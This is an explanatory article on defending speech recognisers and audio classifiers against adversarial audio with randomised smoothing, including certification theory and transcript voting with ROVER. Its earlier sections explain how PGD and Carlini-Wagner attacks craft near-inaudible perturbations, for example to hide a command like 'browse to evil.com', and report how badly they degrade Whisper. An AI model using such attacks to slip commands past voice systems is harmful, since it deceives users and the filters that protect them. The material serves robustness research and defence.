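# Randomised smoothing for speech and audio models: noise scale, L2 attacks and fair comparison with adversarial training

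## What is adversarial audio, and how is the size of an attack measured?

Adversarial audio is a recording altered slightly, by adding a computed signal, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output while a human listener notices little or nothing. Researchers first found such inputs for image classifiers and later extended the method to speech. They are a concern for systems that act on what people say or upload, such as voice assistants, automatic captions and filters that screen audio for hateful content. An attacker could hide a command in an innocent clip, or alter a hateful recording so that its automatic transcript looks harmless.

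Most proposed defences have failed once attackers studied them. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) counts randomised smoothing among the few families of defences that have lasted. In randomised smoothing, a model processes many copies of the same recording, each with different random noise added, and a rule combines the answers. How well this works for speech depends on how large a signal the attacker may add. Researchers measure that size in several ways, which do not always agree.

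### Recordings and the models that process them

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the level of the sound wave at one instant. Speech software usually works with 16,000 samples a second, so a ten-second clip is a point in a space of 160,000 dimensions. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) treats a clip as a vector of signed 16-bit integers, which run from −32,768 to 32,767. Many toolkits divide by 32,768 so that samples lie between −1 and 1, and amplitudes here use that scale. The attacker adds the perturbation $\delta$, a second list of the same length, to the recording $x$ sample by sample.

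Three kinds of model take such clips as input. A command classifier chooses one label from a short fixed list, such as "stop", "left" or "yes". A speech recogniser produces a transcript, and the number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with the length of the clip. OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's wav2vec 2.0 are speech recognisers with public weights. A speaker recogniser identifies the voice regardless of the words, typically by turning each clip into a vector and comparing it with a vector from a known speaker. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) points out that an attacker can target any sentence when attacking a speech recogniser, but only the listed labels when attacking a classifier.

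### The threat model

A threat model sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong output. A targeted attack aims for an output chosen in advance, and a common example is "OK Google, browse to evil.com". Carlini and Wagner considered untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting because an adversary gains little from turning "sentence" into "sentense". Later experiments give reason to take them more seriously, because an untargeted attack can also reduce a whole transcript to gibberish, which amounts to denial of service.

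A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how the model's error changes as each input sample moves up or down. Anyone has this access when the weights are public. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and often builds the perturbation on a similar public model, hoping it will transfer to the target. When a model has a defence, the fair test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of that defence. Most of the experiments assume that the attacker edits the audio file directly. Attacking through a loudspeaker is harder because the room and the microphone distort the perturbation.

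The permitted changes come down to a budget: the largest perturbation that the threat model allows. A budget needs a norm and a unit.

### Norms and decibels

For a perturbation of $n$ samples, the L2 norm and the L-infinity norm are

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\dots+\delta_n^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| .$$

The L2 norm measures a perturbation's total size, and the L-infinity norm measures its peak. For a clip of $n$ samples, they obey $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$, and this range is wide in audio because $n$ is large. A ten-second clip at 16 kHz has 160,000 samples, so a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.36 could be a single click of height 0.36 or a steady hiss of about 0.0009 in every sample. Their L-infinity norms differ by a factor of 400, the square root of 160,000.

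Neither norm takes account of how loud the recording is. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) does:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}\ \text{decibels (dB)}.$$

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) defines the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as $10\log_{10}$ of the ratio of the recording's energy to the perturbation's, which equals $20\log_{10}$ of the ratio of their L2 norms. The recording's norm is ten times the perturbation's at 20 dB and a hundred times at 40 dB, so a higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. To set an L2 budget $\epsilon$ for a particular recording $x$, an experimenter chooses an SNR and calculates $\epsilon=\|x\|_2/10^{\mathrm{SNR}/20}$.

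Two example clips give a feel for the scale. Both have an average level of 0.05, where the average is the root mean square (RMS), the square root of the mean squared sample. A clip's L2 norm is its RMS level times $\sqrt{n}$. The ten-second clip has 160,000 samples and a norm of 0.05 × 400 = 20. The one-second clip has 16,000 samples and a norm of 0.05 × 126.5 = 6.3. At each SNR, the perturbation has the following L2 norm:

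| SNR | Ten-second clip (norm 20) | One-second clip (norm 6.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 2.0 | 0.63 |
| 27 dB | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| 30 dB | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 35 dB | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 40 dB | 0.20 | 0.063 |

An L2 budget in absolute units means little unless you know how long and how loud the recording is. For example, a perturbation of norm 0.36 has an SNR of 35 dB on the ten-second clip but only 25 dB on the one-second clip, because the same perturbation energy is spread over a tenth as many samples.

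Decibel figures from different papers are also not always comparable, because papers calculate them differently. Carlini and Wagner compare the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the recording, so their "−31 dB" does not translate into an SNR of 31 dB. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmental SNR, which averages the signal-to-noise ratio over short frames.

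### What a listener notices

As a rule of thumb, Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, suggest that noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB is acceptable, meaning it does not disturb comprehension, and that noise at 30 to 40 dB is roughly imperceptible. They call both thresholds approximate.

A norm sums a perturbation's squared samples or takes its peak amplitude, ignoring when the sound occurs and at what pitch, though both affect whether people hear it. A loud sound masks a fainter one close to it in pitch, so noise may be inaudible under a vowel but stand out in a pause. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used masking to hide targeted attacks and confirmed with human listeners that the result was effectively imperceptible.

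*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about four hours of Polish speech with unmasked perturbations at 27 dB, where the perturbation carries about one five-hundredth of the speech energy. The speech stayed intelligible, scoring 0.97 out of 1 on a standard measure. It scored only 3.0 on a standard quality measure that runs up to 4.5, mainly because a low hiss remained in the silences between words.

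Xie and colleagues prefer SNR to a norm bound because the ear responds more to energy than to the amplitude of individual samples. This is a fair argument against the L-infinity norm, but SNR is itself a ratio of L2 norms, and it still averages over pauses and vowels together. Segmental SNR, which Pizarro and colleagues use, is closer to human perception, but it doesn't account for pitch either.

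### How attackers find a perturbation

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard untargeted method. The attacker fixes a budget $\epsilon$ and looks for the perturbation within it that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $y$ the correct output and $L$ the loss, the same error measure that training tries to reduce. Starting from silence or a little random noise, the attacker computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $\delta$, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and checks the budget. Under an L2 budget one iteration is

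$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection. If the new perturbation is too large, the projection shrinks every sample by the same factor until the norm equals $\epsilon$. On the ten-second clip at 35 dB, a step that takes the norm to 0.40 would lead to multiplication by 0.36/0.40, or 0.9. Under an L-infinity budget the attacker moves each sample up or down by $\alpha$ according to the sign of its gradient and then cuts off whatever sticks out beyond $\pm\epsilon$. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, ran 200 iterations of the L2 version with steps of $0.1\epsilon$, which took about two minutes on one graphics processor for a typical utterance and a mid-sized Whisper model.

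PGD shows how much harm a perturbation of a given size can do. The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round and searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model output a chosen target $t$. In its basic form the attacker minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\tau .$$

The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to success relative to the size of the perturbation. The cap $\tau$ starts large, and the attacker lowers it each time the model transcribes the target, stopping when the attack finds no solution. The procedure penalises the L2 norm and uses $\tau$ as a hard limit on the L-infinity norm. Since the attack has no fixed budget, the informative result is the SNR at which it succeeds. A higher SNR means a more fragile model.

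Carlini and Wagner tried this on DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser of the time, with 100 recordings and ten wrong target phrases for each. Every attack succeeded, at a mean distortion of −31 dB on their peak-based scale. Each example took roughly an hour to compute, and each extra character in the target phrase raised the distortion by about 0.1 dB. A refined loss lowered the mean distortion to −38 dB, but the resulting clips worked reliably only against a simplified version of the decoder, the component that turns the network's character probabilities into text.

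A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable at that size, but a failed one may just mean that the attack was weak. Robustness figures from PGD or Carlini-Wagner attacks are therefore empirical, and a stronger attack could lower them.

### Word error rate, and how current models fare

For classifiers and speaker recognisers one can count wrong answers. Transcripts can be partly wrong, so researchers use the word error rate (WER). They align the model's transcript with the reference transcript, count the substituted words $S$, deleted words $D$ and inserted words $I$, and divide by the number of words $N$ in the reference:

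$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

If the speaker says "turn off the light" and the model outputs "turn of the night please", the output has two substitutions and one insertion, so the WER is 3/4, or 75%. The WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no upper limit, and an output of six unrelated words would give 150%. For a targeted attack, researchers often compute the WER against the attacker's target sentence instead, so a low WER means the attack worked.

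Olivier and Raj ran L2 PGD attacks on Whisper using 75 English recordings. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 dB, the attack raised the largest model's WER from 1.6% to 45.3%. White noise at 0 dB, which has as much energy as the speech, raised it only to 32.6%. The attack therefore did more harm than random noise with more than fifty times its norm, so a model's tolerance of random noise is a poor guide to its behaviour under attack.

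Newer models are still vulnerable. Nafez and colleagues attacked Whisper-large-v3-turbo at 27 dB on Polish speech and raised its WER from 13.4% to 128%. They also fine-tuned the same model privately on more Polish recordings, which lowered its WER on clean speech to 9.6%. Perturbations computed only on the public version still raised the private model's WER to 68.4%. In a targeted attack, Pizarro and colleagues made an undefended Whisper model transcribe the attacker's sentence exactly for all 100 English recordings they tried. Attacks do not always transfer between models, though. Xie and colleagues raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 from 2% to 35.6% at 20 dB, but their perturbations barely affected Whisper-small, which has a different architecture.

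### Two ways to defend a model

Adversarial training generates attacked inputs while the model is still learning, usually with PGD, and adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on them:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial training is slow for speech because strong attacks take long to compute, and it prepares the model for the norm and budget that the trainer chose. Randomised smoothing is applied when the model is in use. The ordinary network, or base model, processes many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ (the noise scale) added to every sample. The smoothed model's output combines the base model's answers. For class labels, this yields a proof that no perturbation below a certain L2 norm can change the answer.

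## How does Gaussian noise make a classifier's answer provably stable?

A small perturbation can flip a command classifier's answer because the boundary between two labels may pass very close to the clip in some direction. Smoothing replaces the classifier's single answer with a vote over many copies of the clip, each with random Gaussian noise added. If an attacker changes the clip slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts only slightly, so most of the vote stays the same. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives exactly how far the clip can move before the winning label could change.

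### The theorem

Let $f$ be the base model and $\sigma$ the noise scale. The smoothed model $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the clip:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The notation $\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$ means independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every sample. Write $p_A$ for the winning label's share of the vote and $p_B$ for the runner-up's. The theorem states that $g(x+\delta)=g(x)$ for every perturbation with $\|\delta\|_2<R$, where

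$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, which maps 0.5 to 0, 0.841 to 1, 0.977 to 2 and 0.999 to 3.09. The certified radius $R$ therefore grows with the noise scale and with the top class's lead over the runner-up.

The losing labels together hold a share of $1-p_A$, so $p_B$ cannot exceed that. Putting this worst case into the formula gives the version that most researchers use:

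$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

It gives a positive radius only when the winner has more than half the vote.

The theorem holds for any $f$, including a network of any size or design, but a useful radius requires a base model that classifies noisy inputs well. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with $\sigma=0.5$. The smoothed model classified 63.4% of images correctly when the base model was trained with Gaussian augmentation, and 8.4%, about chance level, when it was not.

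The defence predates Cohen and colleagues' work. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2019) gave the first guarantee, under the name PixelDP, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy uses inequalities to limit how much one person's record can change the distribution of a published statistic, and the same inequalities limit how much a small perturbation can shift the vote. Li and colleagues then used information theory to prove a larger radius, though still smaller than the vote shares justify.

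### Why it holds

Suppose there are only two labels, "stop" and "go", and an attack adds a fixed perturbation $\delta$ to a clip $x$. Adding noise to the clean clip produces a cloud $X$ around $x$, and adding noise to the attacked clip produces a cloud $Y$ of the same shape around $x+\delta$. We know only that $f$ labels a share $p_A$ of $X$ as "stop". The smoothed answer is safe if this guarantees that $f$ also labels more than half of $Y$ as "stop".

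Nobody knows the shape of the region that $f$ labels "stop", so assume the worst. Among all regions that hold a share $p_A$ of $X$, look for the one that holds the least of $Y$. Each point $z$ has a kind of exchange rate, the density of $Y$ there divided by the density of $X$:

$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)-\|\delta\|_2^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

A point with a low rate adds a lot to the region's share of $X$ and little to its share of $Y$. The worst region therefore consists of the lowest-rate points, up to the cut-off rate at which it holds $p_A$ of $X$. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. Swapping some of the region's points for outside points that hold the same amount of $X$ replaces rates at or below the cut-off with higher ones, so the region's share of $Y$ can only rise.

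The rate depends on $z$ only through $\delta\cdot(z-x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The points with the lowest rate are therefore those on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.

Only one direction now matters, and along it each cloud is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. For the near side to hold a share $p_A$ of $X$, the boundary must lie at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. The centre of $Y$ is $\|\delta\|_2$ further along, so the near side holds this share of $Y$:

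$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The theorem guarantees the top label more than half the vote exactly when $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $p_A=0.977$, for example, the guarantee holds for perturbations shorter than $2\sigma$. A perturbation of length $\sigma$ leaves "stop" with at least 84% of the vote, and one of length $2\sigma$ could bring it down to 50%.

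Gaussian noise with the same variance in every sample has the same distribution in every direction, so the calculation depends only on the length of $\delta$ and the certified region is a ball in the L2 norm. (A later section explains why an L-infinity budget fits badly inside such a ball.) With more than two labels, the same argument gives the runner-up's largest possible share of $Y$ as $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. Requiring the winner's smallest possible share to exceed this yields the general formula.

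The proof also explains why the noise can be much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a one-second clip, noise with $\sigma=0.01$ has an L2 norm of about 1.26, while the certified radius is at most a few hundredths. The noise is spread over 16,000 directions, and only its component along the perturbation matters in the proof.

Cohen and colleagues proved that $R$ is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone. For any $\delta$ longer than $R$, some base model has the same vote shares at $x$ but a different smoothed answer at $x+\delta$. A particular model may still be stable over a much larger radius than the certified one. Cohen and colleagues constructed models whose smoothed answer is the same for every input, although the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius for them.

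### Computing a certificate

For a neural network, nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, in a procedure they call CERTIFY:

1. Run the base model on a few noisy copies of the input (they used 100) and pick the most common label.
2. Run it on many fresh noisy copies (they used $n=100{,}000$) and count the number $k$ that receive this label.
3. From $k$ and $n$, calculate a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ that exceeds the true share with probability at most $\alpha$ (they used 0.001).
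4. Abstain if the bound is 1/2 or less. Otherwise return the label and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$.

The second batch must be fresh because a label can get the most votes in the first batch partly by luck, and counting the same copies again would inflate its share. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which adapts the procedure to perceptual hashes (fingerprints for recognising altered copies of an image), also specifies independent draws for the two stages.

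Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound from 1934, which is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or more votes out of $n$ would occur with probability exactly $\alpha$. It can be computed as the $\alpha$-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$. The failure probability $\alpha$ is over the random noise draws, so for any given input, there is at most a 0.1% chance that CERTIFY returns an invalid radius.

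The one-second command clip has an L2 norm of 6.3. If $\sigma=0.01$ and "stop" gets the most votes in the first 100 draws and then 9,500 votes in 10,000 fresh draws, the observed share is 0.95 and the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is 0.943. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.943)$ is 1.58, the certified radius is 0.0158. The clip's norm is about 400 times that radius, so the guarantee covers every perturbation with an SNR above 52 dB.

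This is a modest guarantee. Olivier and Raj's attacks on Whisper did heavy damage at 35 dB, and a 35 dB perturbation of this clip has a norm of 0.11, seven times the certified radius. A close vote gives no radius. With 5,050 of 10,000 votes for "stop", the bound would be about 0.49 and CERTIFY would abstain. It needs roughly 5,155 votes to certify anything.

Predicting a label without certifying a radius is much faster. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image for a certificate and 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 draws, though the prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also cause abstentions. A perturbation inside the certified radius cannot change the most probable class, but it can shrink that class's lead to almost nothing, and the prediction procedure will then often abstain.

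The argument relies on counting votes for a single label. Transcription needs a different method, because the transcripts of two noisy copies of a sentence often differ in at least one word.

### The ceiling on the radius

Suppose all $n$ noisy copies come back as "stop". This does not prove that $p_A=1$, because a true share of $p$ would produce a unanimous vote with probability $p^n$. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the solution of $p^n=\alpha$, so the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

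$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

At $\alpha=0.001$, the largest radius that can be certified is $3.20\sigma$ with 10,000 noise draws, $3.81\sigma$ with 100,000 and $4.35\sigma$ with a million. In plots of certified accuracy against radius, the curve slopes down gently and then falls to zero at this limit.

For the command clip with $\sigma=0.01$ and 10,000 draws, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.032, or 46 dB below the speech. Certifying the clip at 35 dB would require $\sigma$ of at least 0.035, even if the base model gave the same answer on every draw. Noise at that level is only 3 dB quieter than the speech.

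### Perturbations many sigma long

More computing power does not get around the ceiling for long, because the two noise clouds soon stop overlapping. The usual measure of overlap is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one region. It is 0 when the clouds coincide and 1 when they share nothing. By the exchange-rate formula above, the region that separates them best is the half of space nearer to $x$. Cloud $X$ lands there with probability $\Phi(\|\delta\|_2/2\sigma)$, and cloud $Y$ with one minus that probability. The difference is

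$$\mathrm{TV}=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right)-1 .$$

The table shows how fast the vote share required by the theorem approaches 1. The third column gives this share for each radius, and the last gives the number of draws that would establish it at $\alpha=0.001$ if every draw agreed.

| Length of perturbation | Total variation | Vote share required | Unanimous draws required |
|---|---|---|---|
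| $1\sigma$ | 0.383 | 84.1% | 40 |
| $2\sigma$ | 0.683 | 97.7% | about 300 |
| $3\sigma$ | 0.866 | 99.87% | about 5,100 |
| $4\sigma$ | 0.954 | 99.997% | about 218,000 |
| $6\sigma$ | 0.997 | all but one in a billion | about 7 billion |
| $10\sigma$ | 0.9999994 | all but one in $10^{23}$ | about $10^{24}$ |

When the Gaussian noise distributions around $x$ and $x+\delta$ barely overlap, the base model's behaviour around $x$ hardly constrains its behaviour around $x+\delta$. With $\sigma=0.01$, a 35 dB perturbation of the command clip has an L2 norm of about $11\sigma$, so the theorem gives no usable guarantee. The smoothed model may still resist attacks of that size, but only experiments can show whether it does.

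### Reducing the number of draws

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images in the standard way would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Better statistical methods can reduce this time while keeping the guarantee intact.

The Clopper-Pearson bound is valid when it is computed once, after a number of draws fixed in advance. Checking the count repeatedly and stopping when it looks good can raise the failure probability above the stated level. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) replaces the bound with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that hold simultaneously after every draw, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. With this method, deciding whether a CIFAR-10 image was certifiable at radius 0.5 took 531 draws on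 average, against 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies a larger radius without extra runs of the network. CERTIFY assumes that the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, which makes the radius smaller than necessary when several labels share them. Bounding each label separately avoids this, but on ImageNet it splits the failure probability $\alpha$ among 1,000 classes, which loosens every bound. The paper's method partitions the classes into groups, so $\alpha$ is typically split only three to five ways.

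Other work in 2026 saves more computation by weakening the guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares in a single pass. They compare its predictions with sampled shares on held-out inputs and subtract a fixed safety margin from every later prediction. On four image datasets, certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the 10,000-draw method. The computation saved exceeded the computation used to prepare the surrogate after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs.

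The main comparison uses a failure probability of 0.25 for both methods, far looser than the usual 0.001. The surrogate's guarantee is an average over inputs and depends on new inputs resembling the held-out ones. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so the safety margin may not hold for an attacked clip.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) addresses that last problem with a test that approves an input if the base model's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. The paper sets the threshold so that, on average over inputs, at most 5% are approved after an attack has flipped the answer. The bound holds even if the attacker perturbs every input within the chosen radius. On ImageNet, the test needs one run of the network, or 51 including the runs that choose the label, compared with 2,000 for the full method.

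The lower-compute test approves fewer images than full sampling certifies: 56% against 70% at radius 0.14, and 29% against 55% at radius 0.5. The 5% error rate is an average, so it can be higher for some kinds of input.

Lin and colleagues avoid running the network on noisy inputs. They use a formula to approximate how noise changes the network's output, then apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to random draws from the approximating distribution. This takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 seconds for standard sampling. But the bound accounts only for sampling error, not for error in the approximation itself.

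Their results suggest that this second error is large. For base models trained without Gaussian augmentation, at $\sigma=0.5$, they report 85.4% of images as correct with a certificate, while direct sampling gives 8.4%. With 100,000 draws, sampling estimates a vote share to within half a percentage point, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. The certificates seem to describe the approximation rather than the smoothed network, so they should not count as proofs about the network.

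### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same within some distance of the input, but it is not evidence that the answer is right or that the input is clean. In their example, a classifier that returns the same label for every input with a vote share of 0.75 receives a certificate every time, though it is usually wrong. An attacked input can also receive a certificate if the attacker has pushed it far enough into the wrong label's region.

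Cullen and colleagues also warn that certified radii show an attacker where not to search, so they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other safeguards and be left with "security theater". They accept that partial protection is better than none but still expect the guarantee to breed complacency. They argue this largely by analogy with differential privacy, where a formal guarantee can turn into advertising.

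Certificates cannot identify attacked inputs, but a defender does not always need to identify them. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain why. If an attacked clip is within distance $r$ of the clean one, a certificate of radius greater than $r$ around the received clip also covers the clean clip, so the smoothed model gives both the same answer.

Cullen and colleagues concede this when the attacker's budget is known to be small enough, but they dispute how often a defender can know that. In the command example, a radius of 0.0158 around the received clip rules out any effect from tampering at a signal-to-noise ratio above 52 dB. An attacker working at 35 dB can move the clip seven times as far, which may be enough to turn "stop" into a "go" with its own certificate.

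## How can many noisy transcripts be combined into one?

A command classifier's votes on noisy copies of a recording concentrate on a few labels, but a speech recogniser has no short list of possible answers. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ different 20-word transcripts, and two transcripts that differ in a single word count as separate answers. In their 2021 work on smoothing for speech recognisers, Olivier and Raj typically got 100 different transcripts from 100 noisy copies of the same recording. Each transcript then gets one vote, far short of half the total, so CERTIFY would abstain.

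The word "sequential" in sequential randomised smoothing refers to the output, which is a sequence of words, and not to the order in which the model processes the noisy copies.

Suppose a recogniser gets each word of a noisy copy right 73% of the time, independently of the other words. It will transcribe a 20-word sentence perfectly about once in 540 attempts, so 100 noisy copies will usually produce no fully correct transcript. But each word will be right in about 73 of the 100 transcripts, so voting word by word could recover the sentence if we can tell which words in different transcripts correspond.

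### Whole-sentence votes and averaged scores

Olivier and Raj compared several ways of using the noisy copies on DeepSpeech2, Baidu's speech recogniser, with English audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. They used noise scales of 0.01 and 0.02. For speech with an RMS level of 0.05, like the two example clips earlier, the noise is 14 dB and 8 dB below the speech, respectively.

The baseline is to transcribe a single noisy copy. A sentence-level majority vote transcribes many copies and returns the most common complete transcript. If all the transcripts differ, the choice among them is arbitrary.

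Averaging the model's scores before decoding avoids the need to compare transcripts. DeepSpeech2 scores every possible character in each short slice of time, called a frame, and then passes the scores to its decoder. Added noise does not shift the speech in time, so a given frame covers the same instant in every noisy copy. One can therefore average the scores frame by frame across the copies and run the decoder once.

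Averaging probabilities gives more weight to confident passes, whether or not they are right. Suppose three passes give "f" a probability of 0.4 and "v" a probability of 0.3 in some frame, while a badly corrupted fourth pass gives "v" 0.99 and "f" almost nothing. The averages are 0.30 for "f" and 0.47 for "v", so the average favours "v" because of one corrupted pass. Giving each pass one vote would have chosen "f". Averaging the network's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities, can make the problem worse because raw scores have no upper limit.

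### Voting word by word with ROVER

Fiscus (1997), in *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates*, introduced ROVER ("recognizer output voting error reduction"), a method developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ROVER aligns the outputs of several speech recognisers in one network of words and votes at each position. It relies on different recognisers making different mistakes. Fiscus combined five systems with word error rates between 44.9% and 50.2%, and a plain vote reduced the rate to 39.7%. Olivier and Raj apply ROVER to a single recogniser, where only the random noise makes the transcripts differ.

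Suppose someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and four noisy copies give these transcripts:

- Pass 1: turn of the kitchen light
- Pass 2: turn off the chicken light
- Pass 3: turn off kitchen light now
- Pass 4: burn off the kitchen light

Every transcript contains an error and no two agree, so a sentence-level vote would return a wrong answer whichever one it picked.

ROVER takes lists of words with their times as input. The times come from DeepSpeech2's frames, which show roughly when the network produced each word. *rover* (2001) documents an option to use the times in the alignment too.

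By default, the program aligns transcripts by spelling, choosing the alignment with the lowest total penalty. The manual for the underlying aligner, NIST's *sclite*, lists penalties of 0 for a matching word, 3 for an inserted or deleted word and 4 for a substitution. With the time option, the penalty for pairing two words is the difference between their start times plus the difference between their end times, and the penalty for leaving a word unpaired is its duration. If "kitchen" runs from 0.60 to 1.00 seconds in one pass and "chicken" from 0.62 to 0.99 in another, the penalty is 0.03 for pairing them and 0.77 for leaving both unpaired, so the aligner treats them as two versions of the same word.

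Aligning all the transcripts at once would require a search with one dimension per transcript, so ROVER adds them one at a time:

1. Pass 1 forms the initial network, a chain of five slots with one word in each.
2. Pass 2 lines up with it word for word. The second slot now holds "of" and "off", and the fourth holds "kitchen" and "chicken".
3. Pass 3 has no "the", so ROVER puts an empty entry in the third slot. It also has an extra "now", for which ROVER opens a sixth slot and fills in empty entries for the two passes already merged. This alignment costs 6, one deletion and one insertion. Pairing the words strictly in order would have produced three substitutions, at a cost of 12.
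4. Pass 4 adds "burn" to the first slot and an empty entry to the last.

The program then votes in each slot, and an empty entry counts as a vote for no word.

| Slot | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn | turn | turn | burn | turn (3 of 4) |
| 2 | of | off | off | off | off (3 of 4) |
| 3 | the | the | (none) | the | the (3 of 4) |
| 4 | kitchen | chicken | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen (3 of 4) |
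| 5 | light | light | light | light | light (4 of 4) |
| 6 | (none) | (none) | now | (none) | no word (3 of 4) |

The result is "turn off the kitchen light", which none of the passes produced.

ROVER has some weaknesses. The order of merging can change the network, and Fiscus does not try to find the best order. ROVER votes on each slot separately, so the winning words may not form a sensible sentence. A lone correct transcript loses to several wrong ones that agree. Ties are also common with few voters. In a test with three recognisers, Fiscus had to break 5,320 ties arbitrarily in roughly 30,000 words. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) uses ROVER to combine different models and breaks ties by the models' average confidence in each word.

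### How much the vote helps

These are the word error rates that Olivier and Raj measured on unattacked speech:

| Method | $\sigma=0.01$ | $\sigma=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy pass | 27% | 63% |
| Sentence-level majority, 100 passes | 27% | 69% |
| Averaged scores | 25% | 62% |
| ROVER, 16 passes | 20% | 50% |

With 100 passes, the sentence-level majority vote does no better than a single pass at a noise scale of 0.01. At 0.02 it does worse, perhaps because the few transcripts that recur are short and missing most of the words. Averaging gains one or two points. ROVER removes about a quarter of the errors at 0.01 and a fifth at 0.02.

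Voting improves the transcript at 0.02, even though a single pass gets more than half the words wrong, because a word needs only more votes than any rival in its slot. If 6 of 16 passes have the correct word and the other ten are spread evenly over five different mistakes, the correct word still wins.

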